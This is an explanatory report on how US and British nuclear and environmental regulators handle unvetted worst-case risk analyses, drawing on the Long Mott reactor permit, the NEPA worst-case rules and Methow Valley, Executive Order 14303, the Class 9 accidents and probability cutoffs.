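# How regulators treat unvetted worst-case risk scenarios before they enter licensing and safety cases

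## What an unvetted worst-case analysis is and where it meets a licence or safety case

A worst-case analysis estimates the most severe outcome an action could have, often without a well-supported probability. Regulators that license dangerous technology receive many of them, such as a calculation that a reactor's fuel would fail in an accident the designers expect it to survive, or a flood study in which water rises above the plant's defences. An analysis is unvetted until the body that must decide whether to rely on it has evaluated it. Licensing continues in the meantime, so the regulator has to decide how to handle the analysis before anyone knows whether it is right.

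Much of the written procedure for handling unvetted worst-case analyses comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The agency's engineers and lawyers are called "the staff", and the five commissioners who head it are called "the Commission".

### From application to permit

In March 2025 Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, applied to build four reactors beside Dow's Seadrift works in Calhoun County, Texas. The reactors use helium as coolant and pebbles filled with small coated particles as fuel. The resulting permit was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly sixty years, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*.

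An applicant starts with its own preliminary safety analysis report, describing the site, the design and the accidents the plant must cope with. In NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a 2025 history, Hossein Nourbakhsh sorts abnormal events into three classes. Events in the first class will probably happen at least once in a plant's life, and the plant should come through them with no fuel damage. The second class is design-basis accidents, which nobody expects but which the plant must withstand with limited fuel damage at most and with off-site consequences kept within limits. The third is severe accidents, in which several things fail together and the core is heavily damaged; in the worst scenarios it melts and the containment fails. Safety analysis reports do not usually cover severe accidents, which are analysed in probabilistic risk assessments that estimate how often each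 chain of failures would occur and what it would release. An alarming analysis may therefore concern an event that the applicant's main safety document leaves out.

NRC staff check the applicant's claims and record their judgment in a safety evaluation report. They finished the Long Mott evaluation in October 2026, using information the company had submitted through September. In the *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026), they found reasonable assurance, based on the preliminary design, that the final design would conform to the design basis with adequate margin. They recommended that the Commission make the safety findings required for a permit.

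A panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the safety questions independently and reports to the Commission. Its involvement starts before the evaluation is finished. On NRC's schedule for Long Mott, the staff were to begin talking to the committee as soon as their managers had approved portions of the text. The committee looked only at the unique, novel and noteworthy topics and reported on 16 October 2026. A rule published in November would make that narrow focus general. It limits the committee to reviews the agency thinks the statute requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant adverse comments arrive by 17 December.

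Disputes go to a licensing board, a panel of administrative judges. Anyone whose interests a plant may affect can ask for a hearing, but must submit at least one "contention", a specific objection that passes six tests of admissibility. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on a construction permit even if nobody objects, as the agency noted in the Federal Register (2026).

On radiological safety matters that no party disputed, licensing boards were "neither required nor expected" to duplicate the review by the staff and the committee. James Yore, head of the licensing board panel, quoted this from the rules then in force, in a memorandum that Case (1978) passed to the Commission in *Reconsideration of Board Notification Procedure*. Under that rule, an analysis that the staff leave out and no party raises has no ordinary way of reaching the judges on a board. Board notification, the staff's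 duty to send boards new information bearing on a pending case, exists to close that gap.

In August 2025, a local environmental group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, petitioned to intervene in the Long Mott licensing case. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026) admitted only two objections, both to Long Mott Energy's finances. The board issued it in January, nine months before the staff's safety evaluation. Long Mott Energy then supplemented its application, and the board dismissed both objections as moot, as the Commission recounted in August in NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026). By then, Waterkeeper had asked the Commission to review the board's rulings, including those on fuel safety. Dow announced the permit on 9 November 2026. Loading fuel will require a separate operating licence.

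New hearing rules apply to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Hearings used to wait for the staff's technical review. Under the new rules, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reported that the agency's general counsel expects hearings to end with that review or before it. Judges may therefore take evidence on a worst-case analysis while the staff are still assessing it.

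### Rule-based review and the safety case

In the rule-based American licensing system, the applicant shows that its design meets each regulation or asks for an exemption. An objector has to name the regulation and the passage of the application that breaches it. Waterkeeper lost much of its case on this point. It argued that the plant did not meet a containment criterion in NRC guidance. But guidance does not bind applicants, and Long Mott Energy had proposed its own criterion, which Waterkeeper never mentioned in its petition.

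A British nuclear operator, by contrast, must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The law requires the operator to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable but mostly lets it choose how. The Office for Nuclear Regulation judges whether the argument holds, and the operator must keep the case up to date while the plant runs. A critic can challenge any claim in the argument, or the evidence for it, without showing that the operator broke a rule.

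The weakness of a safety case is that the people arguing for safety also choose which evidence to look for. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The American and British systems overlap. NRC staff wrote of Long Mott's "safety case", and British assessors work from detailed published principles. Some AI developers have since adopted the safety case format.

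### Four kinds of author

Regulators receive alarming analyses from their own contractors, applicants' contractors, dissenting staff and outsiders. These sources differ mainly in what information they can see and who has to respond to them.

The regulator's contractors, often national laboratories, work on questions the agency has chosen. Their reports in the agency's main technical series carry a notice that the views in them are "not necessarily those of the NRC". The same page states that binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. The notice has the same wording whether a report went through years of peer review or nobody at the agency has opened it, so it is not a warning about quality, though people sometimes read it as one. Nourbakhsh's history, written inside the advisory committee's own office, has a similar line stating that the views are his alone.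 These disclaimers identify whose views a report contains but don't show whether anyone has checked its findings, so they give no reason to use or reject them.

An applicant's contractor, such as the firm that models floods at the site or the one that tests the fuel, may have the best data, but the applicant decides what goes into the application. NRC rules require applicants to report information with significant implications for public safety, but the applicant is the first to judge what is significant.

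Staff who dissent know the file and the agency's reasoning. Their colleagues have often already heard and rejected the argument, so a dissenter's analysis may be partly vetted by the time it becomes a formal objection. The remaining dispute is whether those colleagues examined it properly.

Outsiders have the least access. Waterkeeper asked for access to sensitive parts of the Long Mott application on 20 June 2025 and received them, under a protective order, on 29 July. It filed its petition on 11 August and its objection based on the sensitive material two weeks later. The board rejected that objection in a separate decision, which it did not at first make public.

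### What "unvetted" means

Waterkeeper's expert, Edwin Lyman, made the most alarming claim in the case, that temperatures would approach 2,000°C and stay above 1,800°C for a sustained period if the reactor lost pressure and coolant flow. Tests had shown the coated fuel particles to be stable only up to 1,600°C, and at 1,800°C failures could increase tenfold or more. This matters because the design relies heavily on those coatings to hold in radioactive material and has no conventional leak-tight containment building.

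The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board did not examine the temperatures or decide whether Lyman was right. It explained that judges do not weigh the merits when they rule on admissibility. They considered whether the application contained a schedule for settling open research questions before construction ended, as the regulations require. At first it had none for fuel testing, but the company filed one about six weeks after the petition, which resolved the complaint that the schedule was missing. Lyman had also pointed out that similar tests at Idaho National Laboratory took ten years. The judges replied that this did not show the company would be unable to finish by 2033.

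An analysis is therefore unvetted for a particular body until that body has evaluated whether to rely on it. A paper that has passed a journal's peer review may still be unvetted for the NRC, and the staff may have vetted an analysis that a board has not. An analysis that a body rejects only on procedural grounds remains unvetted for that body.

Reassuring claims can be unvetted too. Long Mott Energy argued that its passive safety systems ruled out a core melt, so people living within fifty miles should not get the automatic right to take part that neighbours of large reactors have. The board answered that relying on the application's safety claims before anyone had determined they were correct would take "significant bootstrapping".

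An unvetted analysis has not been checked, so it is too early to call it wrong. Whether a scenario has been vetted is also separate from how often it would happen. Regulators have vetted plenty of very improbable scenarios, and an unchecked one may turn out to be fairly likely.

The term "conservative" causes more confusion. It means that the analyst chose inputs that overstate the harm. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published the first estimates of the consequences of a severe reactor accident. According to the NRC history, the commission's analysts used conservative values for many factors. They had no technique for calculating the probability of such accidents, though experts agreed that it was exceedingly low. Pessimistic inputs do not amount to a check, because an analyst can exaggerate every number and still miss the mechanism that does the most damage.

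### Worst cases and bounding cases

A bounding case is a deliberately pessimistic assumption that covers many outcomes at once. It sets a level of harm at least as great as any accident under consideration could cause, even if no real accident could reach that level. A worst-case analysis is an attempt to find the greatest harm that one of those accidents could really cause, usually with an account of how it would happen.

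The Atomic Energy Commission adopted a bounding case for reactor sites in 1962. Its engineers assumed that the core melted and that all the noble gases, half the iodine and 1 percent of the solid material reached the containment instantly, although a real meltdown would take time. If radiation doses beyond the site stayed within limits even on this assumption, the Commission did not need to work out which sequence of failures was most likely. It later used the same figures for containment leak rates, cleanup sprays and control room conditions.

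A bound fails when *S* leaves something out. The 1962 approach assumed that the containment would hold. By the mid-1960s, proposed plants had grown much larger, and the advisory committee worried that if emergency cooling failed, a melting core could breach the containment. More pessimistic assumptions about iodine inside an intact building do not cover that scenario. At the committee's urging, the agency set up a task force on core meltdown in 1966.

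The regulations still require applicants to assume a release of the kind a substantial meltdown would cause. Long Mott Energy asked for a partial exemption. Lyman's temperatures seem most relevant to that request, since the case for relaxing the assumption depends on how well the fuel stays intact. The board faulted the petition for not engaging with the company's reasons for the exemption.

### Four treatments and two errors

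A regulator with an unvetted analysis can exclude it, review it, monitor it or disclose it. Each option risks dismissing a real danger or acting on a false one.

Excluding a scenario means leaving it out of the decision, either for procedural reasons, as the Long Mott board did, or because a quick screening test puts it below some threshold. The risk is that the scenario is real. If officials loosen the screen to avoid excluding a real scenario, more false alarms get through and start to shape designs.

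In a review, someone qualified checks the analysis before anyone relies on it. Reviewers can mistakenly dismiss a real hazard or confirm an imaginary one. The check also takes time, and a regulator that holds up the licence in the meantime is partly acting on the claim, while one that proceeds is partly setting it aside.

A regulator that monitors a scenario records it, gathers data and lets the plant run. People remain exposed to any real danger until the evidence arrives, and the regulator and the plant's owner may spend years and a good deal of money on a false one.

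Disclosure means giving the decision-maker the analysis and stating plainly that nobody has checked it. The decision-maker may then discount it because it is unchecked, or give a frightening number more weight than is justified.

In principle, acting is worthwhile when *pH* > *K*, where *p* is the probability that the harm will occur unless the regulator acts, *H* is the size of the harm and *K* is the cost of preventing it. With an unvetted analysis, *H* comes from the analysis itself, and *p* either comes from there too or is missing. The regulator is also likely to learn of a needless delay sooner than of a real danger it dismissed. The delay costs money at once and the applicant will complain about it, while the danger may stay hidden for decades because the accident is rare.

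## Legal tests that separate a credible scenario from a conjecture

American law has several tests for which scenarios an agency must take seriously, even when the agency has no reliable probability for comparing *pH* with *K*. The longest dispute over such a test arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, signed on 1 January 1970. The Act requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that could significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a reactor. The statement must describe the action's effects and the alternatives to it.

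### The 1978 worst-case rule

The Council on Environmental Quality, part of the Executive Office of the President, oversees the Act. In 1978 it issued regulations for all federal agencies, and one of them dealt with an agency that does not know what its project will do. The Federal Register (1985) reprinted the rule when the Council proposed to change it. An agency with a gap in its information had to work through four steps:

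1. Say plainly that the information is missing or that scientists are uncertain.
2. Get the information, if it is essential to choosing among the alternatives and the cost is not exorbitant.
3. If the cost is exorbitant, or nobody knows how to get the information, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the harm it might do.
4. If the project still goes ahead, write a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable or improbable that outcome is.

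*Worst Case Analysis* (Vicki O'Meara Masterman, 1989), a critical history by a former government lawyer, describes an example from 1981 guidance in which a cooling-water plant would suck in an unknown number of young fish. The agency had to disclose and consider the possible loss of the whole fishery. The rule did not forbid any project, and it required a worst-case analysis only from agencies that went ahead without finding the missing facts.

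Judges enforced the rule strictly. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Army Corps of Engineers had studied a supertanker port in Galveston Bay without analysing the loss of a tanker's entire cargo, which it considered too remote. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost, 1983) explains that the court rejected this reason because the rule already accounted for remoteness by requiring the agency to state the spill's probability. Nicholas Yost had led the drafting of the regulations as the Council's general counsel.

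The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in 1984, when it ordered the Bureau of Land Management to write a worst-case analysis that assumed the herbicides it sprayed on forests caused cancer. The bureau protested that no credible data showed cancer at any dose but, as Masterman noted, no conclusive data showed a safe dose either.

By then the Council was already trying to narrow the rule. In August 1983 it proposed that agencies skip the analysis for effects below an initial threshold of probability. Critics said this would weaken the study of improbable catastrophes, and the Council withdrew the idea six months later. It then put five questions to the public, received 161 responses, and in 1985 proposed to drop the worst-case requirement.

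The Council complained that worst-case analysis had no limit, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, had told it that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". Agencies were also spending time and money on analyses that their decision-makers did not find useful. The Council admitted that the official record did not explain why its predecessors had chosen worst-case analysis. Apparently they had wanted to stop agencies from ignoring uncertainties.

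### The 1986 replacement

The final rule, published in the Federal Register (1986) on 25 April, still required agencies to disclose missing information and to obtain it unless the cost, including delay and staff time as well as money, was exorbitant. If the information was still missing, the agency had to say so in the impact statement, explain why it mattered, summarize the existing credible scientific evidence, and give its own evaluation using methods that scientists generally accept. The Council also removed the weighing of need against risk, which it thought belonged in the final decision.

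Agencies still had to treat improbable catastrophes as "reasonably foreseeable" and evaluate them if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on pure conjecture and was within the rule of reason.

The Council declined to define "credible scientific evidence" tightly because the rule covered so many kinds of project. It took "credible" in its dictionary sense, capable of being believed, and "scientific" to mean that the evidence came from methodical study, which could include economic or historical work. Agencies did not have to wait for scientists to agree. They had to report "responsible opposing views" that met the same standard, including minority views, and could then say which view they found most convincing. The standard was fairly lenient toward unvetted analyses, because the Council expected agencies to use peer review among other methods but did not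 require it before an analysis could go into the statement.

The exclusion of "pure conjecture" concerned the connection between the project and the harm. In 1985 the Council had described conjecture as lacking "a sound rationale or valid data" and given the herbicide case as its example. On an ordinary reading, a chain of events with one guessed link and five well-supported ones is hardly *pure* conjecture, and the Council never set a limit on how many guesses a chain could contain.

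The *rule of reason* came from the courts. In a 1973 case about the Atomic Energy Commission's breeder reactor programme, judges held that an agency need not "foresee the unforeseeable", but could not refuse to write an impact statement merely because doing so involved forecasting. In 1974, another court excused agencies from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences. The Council regarded the credible-evidence condition as one component of the rule of reason, so the conditions overlap, and an agency that wanted to drop a scenario could often cite more than one.

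The Council's 1985 proposal made scientific credibility the "threshold" that triggered the duty. In 1986 the Council agreed with a commenter that missing information was the trigger, and that credibility was the standard for the analysis that followed. If credibility had remained the trigger, an agency could have ignored both a poorly supported scenario and the gap in knowledge behind it. Under the final rule, it could drop the scenario but still had to disclose the gap.

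Agencies no longer had to indicate how probable the outcome was, though the Council encouraged them to do so when the data were fairly reliable. Neither version of the rule contained a numerical cutoff like those nuclear regulators use.

### Methow Valley

The Ninth Circuit continued to require worst-case analyses after 1986, reasoning that the Council could not repeal the 1978 rule because the rule only wrote down what courts had already held. In one case, the Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort at Sandy Butte in Washington State, on the range of a migrating mule deer herd. The court held that if the Forest Service could not predict the effect on the herd, it had to analyse the worst case.

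In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. The justices found that earlier courts had required agencies to describe effects even under substantial uncertainty, but had not required a worst-case analysis. The 1978 rule requiring one might well have been a permissible way to apply the Act, but the Council on Environmental Quality could still replace it. The Council had good reason to do so, since the new rule would keep agencies from "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

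The opinion also made clear that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". If the Forest Service had followed the procedure, it could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost. The dispute over worst-case analysis was therefore about what officials and the public get to read before a decision, and whether it helps them.

### For and against writing down the worst case

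Supporters valued the worst-case analysis because it exposed gaps in an agency's knowledge. Yost argued that an agency that cannot find out what its project will do, or will not pay to find out, should at least consider the worst that might happen before it "plunges ahead". He rejected any threshold of likelihood because nobody in their right mind would build a project if a catastrophe were probable, so the analysis is needed precisely for improbable catastrophes. He wrote that nobody puts a reactor in downtown Washington because of what could happen there. He also pointed to the NRC, which, like its predecessor, had long treated the most severe reactor accidents as too improbable to occur. After the 1978 rules and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require environmental reviews to consider them.

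Opponents answered that worst-case analysis produces endless speculation. Masterman argued that the worst imaginable outcome may rest on a long series of conjectures, and that officials could then justifiably give it little weight. In her view, a duty meant to make them take environmental harm seriously would lead them to discount it. She also expected agencies to devote their limited resources to worst cases that would withstand a court challenge, rather than to better methods such as risk analysis.

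Yost thought the burden was small. Fewer than 500 projects a year needed an impact statement, only a small share of those involved missing information of this kind, and in four years the rule had led to fewer than five published court decisions. Litigation grew after he wrote, and by 1989 Masterman listed about a dozen Ninth Circuit cases. But in five of the eight appeals she cited in a footnote, the judges either accepted the agency's worst-case analysis or decided it didn't need one. Agencies could evidently write an analysis that satisfied a court. That doesn't answer Slovic's objection, since a judge may accept an analysis that a risk specialist would call arbitrary.

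*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, a 1989 note in a UCLA law journal, gives a less flattering explanation for the repeal. It argues that the rule worked, and that agencies wanted it gone because they hated having to admit that a favoured dam might ruin a famous fishing river. Businesses and federal agencies sent 91 of the 161 responses to the Council's questions, so it is not very surprising that most respondents reported problems. These figures are consistent with the note's theory but do not confirm it, since agencies would complain about a useless duty as much as an embarrassing one.

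The note's best-known example is the *Exxon Valdez*. On 24 March 1989, while the justices were preparing their opinion, the tanker hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. Exxon described it as the first such spill in nine thousand tanker passages through the sound. The example is a strong argument against dropping scenarios merely because they are improbable, but a much weaker one for preferring the 1978 rule to its replacement. Tankers were known to be capable of spilling oil, and the 1986 rule still covered improbable disasters with that kind of support. The two rules differ in cases like the herbicides, where nobody knows whether the harm can happen at all. In those cases, the 1978 rule could produce a frightening scenario that may be fiction, while the 1986 rule could leave a gap that officials may read as zero risk, although it required the agency to disclose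 that the information was missing.

### What the 2025 withdrawal left

No government-wide rule now requires the label. In February 2025 the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act, effective that April, after President Trump revoked President Carter's 1977 order, on which they were based. The withdrawn regulations included the 1986 conditions, which had been amended but were still in force.

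The Act itself remains in force, and since Congress amended it in 2023 it has required an account of "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects. Each agency now decides in its own procedures what to do about missing information. Under *Methow Valley*, the Act still does not require a worst-case analysis, though the part of the opinion that deferred to the Council's regulation now has little to apply to. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of impact statements. Outsiders whose scenario an agency leaves out can still go to court, but they have less legal text to cite.

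### The order on "Gold Standard Science"

US Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (23 May 2025), covers the science behind nearly all federal decisions, not just environmental statements. Federal employees must be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenario is "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

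Read literally, the limit applies only to scenarios that are both highly unlikely and overly precautionary, so it would not cover a well-documented account of a rare disaster. The order gives no number for "highly unlikely", and its exception for pertinent scenarios is broad enough that a reactor regulator could use it for most severe accidents. The limit also covers only relying on a scenario in a decision, so staff can still study one. An agency head can ask the White House budget office for a waiver, and decides alone how far the order applies to national security work.

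The order requires agencies to hold contractors to the same rules as employees, to the extent practicable and lawful. For a national laboratory writing an accident study, this could matter more than the limit itself. The laboratory would have to be open about how likely a scenario is, even if nobody has estimated it, and a cautious manager might prefer to leave the scenario out. But the order also requires staff to document uncertainty, and it tells agencies to allow for dissenting scientific views when they update their integrity policies. A senior appointee in each agency, usually a political one, handles alleged violations.

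The order justifies the limit partly by pointing to a National Marine Fisheries Service assessment of how the lobster fishery affected the endangered North Atlantic right whale. The White House says the assessment used a projection that the agency admitted was a worst case and thought "very likely" wrong. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled for the lobstermen, holding that the agency could not resolve scientific uncertainty by giving the species the benefit of the doubt.

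The order relies on that ruling for more than it decided. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to ensure that their actions are "not likely to jeopardize" a protected species, and to use the best available data. A worst case is a poor guide to what is likely, and in the whale assessment it helped to determine the legal conclusion. In an impact statement, a worst case is one piece of information among others, and the official may disregard it. A court could therefore object to relying on a worst case in a species assessment and consistently allow one in an impact statement.

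Executive Order 14300, on reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), directs the agency to revise its reactor oversight and security rules so that they respond to "credible risks". The order does not define "credible", so the NRC will have to decide whether a risk's credibility depends on its probability, the evidence for it, or both.

### What an outsider must show a licensing board

A licensing board applies a different kind of test, one that depends heavily on how the objector presents the claim. Under the NRC's six requirements, a petitioner must:

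- state a specific issue;
- explain its basis briefly;
- show that it falls within the scope of the case;
- show that it matters to a finding the agency has to make;
- give the supporting facts or expert opinions, with their sources;
- show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by citing the disputed passages of the application or identifying what it wrongly omits.

Petitioners need not prove any of this. An expert's opinion is enough, although the Commission has long refused to accept an expert's conclusion without the reasoning behind it. According to the National Law Review, the NRC proposed this year to make petitioners argue the merits before a board ruled on admissibility, but then dropped the idea. Its new hearing rules do also require petitioners to identify the legal requirement behind their objection and to say whether they are alleging that something in the application is inadequate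 or missing. The distinction matters because an applicant can defeat a claim of omission by supplying the missing item, as Long Mott Energy did with its fuel-testing schedule.

The burden rises sharply once a board has closed the evidentiary record. A request to reopen it must be timely, although a board may accept a late one on an exceptionally grave issue. The request must also raise a significant safety or environmental question, show that the new evidence would probably have changed the result, and include supporting affidavits from qualified people. The National Law Review reports that, under the new rules, each case will also have a standard completion date, after which any new issue must meet the reopening standard. The NRC expects most hearings to finish within about a year. A contractor's alarming test result can easily arrive later than that, and anyone raising it would then have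 to meet the reopening standard even if no one could have known of the result sooner.

A petitioner that fails at the board also loses most of its access to the courts. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Texas and a land company that had challenged a licence for storing nuclear waste in West Texas. As Dykema's *Decision Alert* explains, neither had become a party to the NRC's proceeding, so neither could challenge the licence itself. At most, they could have asked a court to review the refusal to admit them to the proceeding.

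### One scenario under each test

Suppose a company wants to build a reactor on a river below an old earth dam. A retired engineer sends the regulator a memo describing a scenario in which the dam fails, the flood carries debris into both of the plant's cooling-water intakes, and the pool that holds the used fuel boils dry and catches fire. The engineer calculated the height of the flood with a standard published method. No data exist for the debris, so the engineer assumed that both intakes would stay blocked for two weeks. The memo gives no probability. Nobody knows how strong the dam is, and testing it would mean draining the reservoir at exorbitant cost.

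The table treats each test as if it applied to this invented memo.

| Test | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 rule | The agency writes up the fire as its worst case and comments on the probability | The dam's strength is unknown and too costly to establish |
| 1986 rule | The agency evaluates the flood and discloses the gap, but may omit the fire | The flood has an accepted method behind it; the blocked intakes have no data |
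| The Act alone, since 2025 | The agency probably covers the flood and has wide discretion over the fire | Its own procedures, and its view of what is reasonably foreseeable |
| Executive Order 14303 | Staff may study the fire but might not be able to base a requirement on it | How unlikely and how precautionary they judge it, and whether it is pertinent |
| Admission by a licensing board | Rejected as sent; a rewritten version has a chance | A legal requirement, a cited passage of the application and an expert's reasons |
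| Reopening a closed record | Almost certainly rejected | Nothing in the memo shows that the licence decision would have changed |

The 1978 rule is the only one that brings the fire before the decision-maker regardless of how well the engineer supported it. A study of how debris clogs intakes at a similar plant would make little difference under that rule, but it could get the fire considered under the 1986 rule, which would otherwise exclude it. A request to reopen the record would have no chance without similar evidence. Before a licensing board, a good lawyer might help more than the study, because the board could admit a rewritten memo whose central assumption is still weak and reject a careful debris study whose author never cited the application.

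The result of the executive order's test is the hardest of these to predict. Two officials could agree on every fact in the memo and still disagree about whether assuming two weeks of blocked intakes is overly precautionary, or whether a fuel fire at the plant is pertinent to licensing it.

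## Accidents left out because they are judged too improbable

Nuclear regulators also exclude accidents they judge too rare, even when every step of the analysis has enough good data behind it to pass the "pure conjecture" test. For example, the design basis may require a plant to survive the break of a large pipe, but not the same break with every emergency pump out of action, because regulators have decided that the second accident is too improbable to design for. In the early decades of nuclear power, they made that decision without being able to say how improbable the accident was.

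### Class 9

In December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed rules on how applicants should discuss accidents in their environmental reports. The commission sorted accidents into nine classes. Class 1 covered trivial accidents, and Class 8 contained the design-basis accidents. Class 9 covered chains of failures more severe than the design basis, and applicants did not have to discuss them. The commission conceded that the consequences "could be severe", but judged the probability so small that the environmental risk was "extremely low".

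The commission gave no figure for that probability. It cited good practice, such as multiple physical barriers, quality assurance and continued testing. These are reasons to expect few accidents, but they do not show how few. Commenters complained that the proposal had no supporting analysis. In early 1980 Harold Denton, who ran the office that regulated reactors, told the commissioners in a draft policy paper, *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, that the agency still hadn't answered them. The 1971 proposal never became a final rule, but environmental statements followed it for eight years with few exceptions. The accident section of each statement took about one day of staff work.

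The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, was the first detailed estimate of reactor accident risks. It found that Class 9 accidents dominated the risk, so applicants had been leaving out the accidents that contributed most to it. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and believed that its error bounds were "greatly understated".

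The staff did make exceptions and analyse some accidents they considered improbable. Offshore Power Systems wanted to manufacture floating nuclear plants, and a molten core could have dropped through the hull into the water. The staff thought a meltdown no more likely at a floating plant than on land, but they analysed it anyway because contaminated water could carry radiation to people.

In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Denton's staff considered moving accidents of that kind into Class 8 and keeping a smaller Class 9 for very unlikely ones. They decided they couldn't draw that line while the agency was rethinking the design basis. They recommended abolishing the classes, and the Commission did so in June 1980. Environmental statements would now discuss core melts, giving about equal attention to the probability of a release and to the probability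 of its consequences. Denton expected each discussion to run 10 or 15 pages and, after the first, to take one or two months of staff time.

### The generic finding for licence renewals

The new policy required the NRC to discuss severe accidents, but the agency could still conclude that they had little effect on the environment. For licence renewals, it reaches that conclusion once for all plants, in a generic environmental impact statement. By the end of 2024, the NRC had renewed the licences of 85 of the 94 operating US reactors at least once.

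The generic statement, first issued in 1996 and last revised in 2024, rates the environmental impact of severe accidents as "small". The rating is based on the consequences multiplied by their probability, so an accident that could devastate a region can still be rated small if it is improbable enough. A renewal applicant can rely on the rating without repeating the analysis.

The antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club challenged the 2024 revision in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. They argued that the NRC had not properly considered how ageing parts and a changing climate would affect the risk of a severe accident. At the hearing in October 2025, Judge Patricia Millett asked how an assessment could be reasonable if it covered past risk and not "the risk to come", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025).

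The court ruled for the NRC on 21 July 2026 in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, with Judge Garcia (2026) writing for a unanimous panel that included Millett. The decision relied heavily on the margin between the NRC's 1996 upper bounds on severe accident risk and its 2024 estimates, which were on average about 120 times lower. The NRC had set the 1996 bounds deliberately high and had judged even those risks small. The agency described the change as a decrease of more than 10,000 percent, although dividing a number by 120 reduces it by about 99 percent. Other factors the NRC examined would raise the risk by a factor of four or five, far less than the margin.

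The NRC had assumed that ageing parts would keep failing at a constant rate, because its maintenance and inspection rules are meant to keep them near that rate. The same court had rejected a similar argument in 2012, when the agency relied on past leaks and its own monitoring to answer a question about future leaks from spent-fuel pools. Garcia distinguished the two cases because this time the NRC had analysed future accidents and used its rules only to support one assumption. On climate, the agency had found that storms and floods generally add much less risk than earthquakes and fires, and that the margin was large enough to allow for a good deal of error. No party had offered any estimate, "or even speculation", that worse storms could meaningfully reduce that margin.

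This is a much better basis for exclusion than the one for Class 9, since the NRC published its calculations and critics can check them. But the margin is an average, so some plants have less of it. It also compares two sets of risk estimates, and if both omit the same way for an accident to start, the ratio does not reflect the omission. The demand for an estimate is hard for the groups to meet. They complained partly that nobody knows how some parts will behave in very old reactors, and an outsider is badly placed to estimate what the agency itself has not measured.

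A party to a renewal case can still ask the NRC to waive the generic finding for a specific plant by submitting an affidavit that describes special circumstances there. Applicants must also disclose significant new information they know about. Beyond Nuclear's *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing* (2026) called the decision a "shocking disregard" for worsening weather. The National Law Review reported that a separate proposal from July would end the NRC's practice of publishing draft environmental statements for comment. Outsiders would have one fewer opportunity to submit the sort of estimate that the court found missing.

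### Cutoffs and what they count

Elsewhere, regulators use explicit probability thresholds. The NRC's Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff use to review applications, has one for accidents at nearby factories and railways and another for aircraft crashes. A separate NRC guide uses one to set the tornado a plant must withstand. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives a general threshold for external hazards in its safety assessment principles. The American rule for Yucca Mountain, the proposed burial site for spent nuclear fuel in Nevada, sets the lowest of these thresholds.

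| Document | What the cutoff applies to | Annual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Review Plan, nearby industry and transport | Off-site accidents that would cause radiation doses above the siting limits | About 1 in 10 million, or 1 in a million if good arguments show that the real figure is lower |
| Standard Review Plan, aircraft | Crashes that would cause doses above those limits | About 1 in 10 million |
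| NRC tornado guide | Winds stronger than the design must withstand | 1 in 10 million |
| British safety assessment principles | A whole type of external hazard at the site | 1 in 10 million |
| Yucca Mountain rule | A natural event or process that could affect the repository | 1 in 100 million |

Four of these rows contain the same number, but the standards are not equally strict. For aircraft, the number applies to crashes that release dangerous amounts of radiation, so an analyst may count only the fraction of crashes that would do so. For tornadoes, it applies to the wind itself, and a stronger wind would not necessarily damage the reactor. A regulator that applied the tornado standard to aircraft would have to consider many more crashes.

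The repository cutoff of 1 in 100 million a year is so low because the site has to contain waste for so long. That yearly chance adds up to about 1 in 10,000 over ten thousand years, and to about 1 in 100 over the million years that the safety standard now covers. In 1996 a panel of ten experts estimated the chance that magma would rise through the repository, and later work with their judgments put the mean at about 1.7 in 100 million a year, just above the cutoff. The Department of Energy therefore had to model an eruption through nuclear waste. The panel's uncertainty range extended well to both sides of the cutoff, so a slightly different group of experts could have produced an estimate low enough to leave the eruption out of the analysis.

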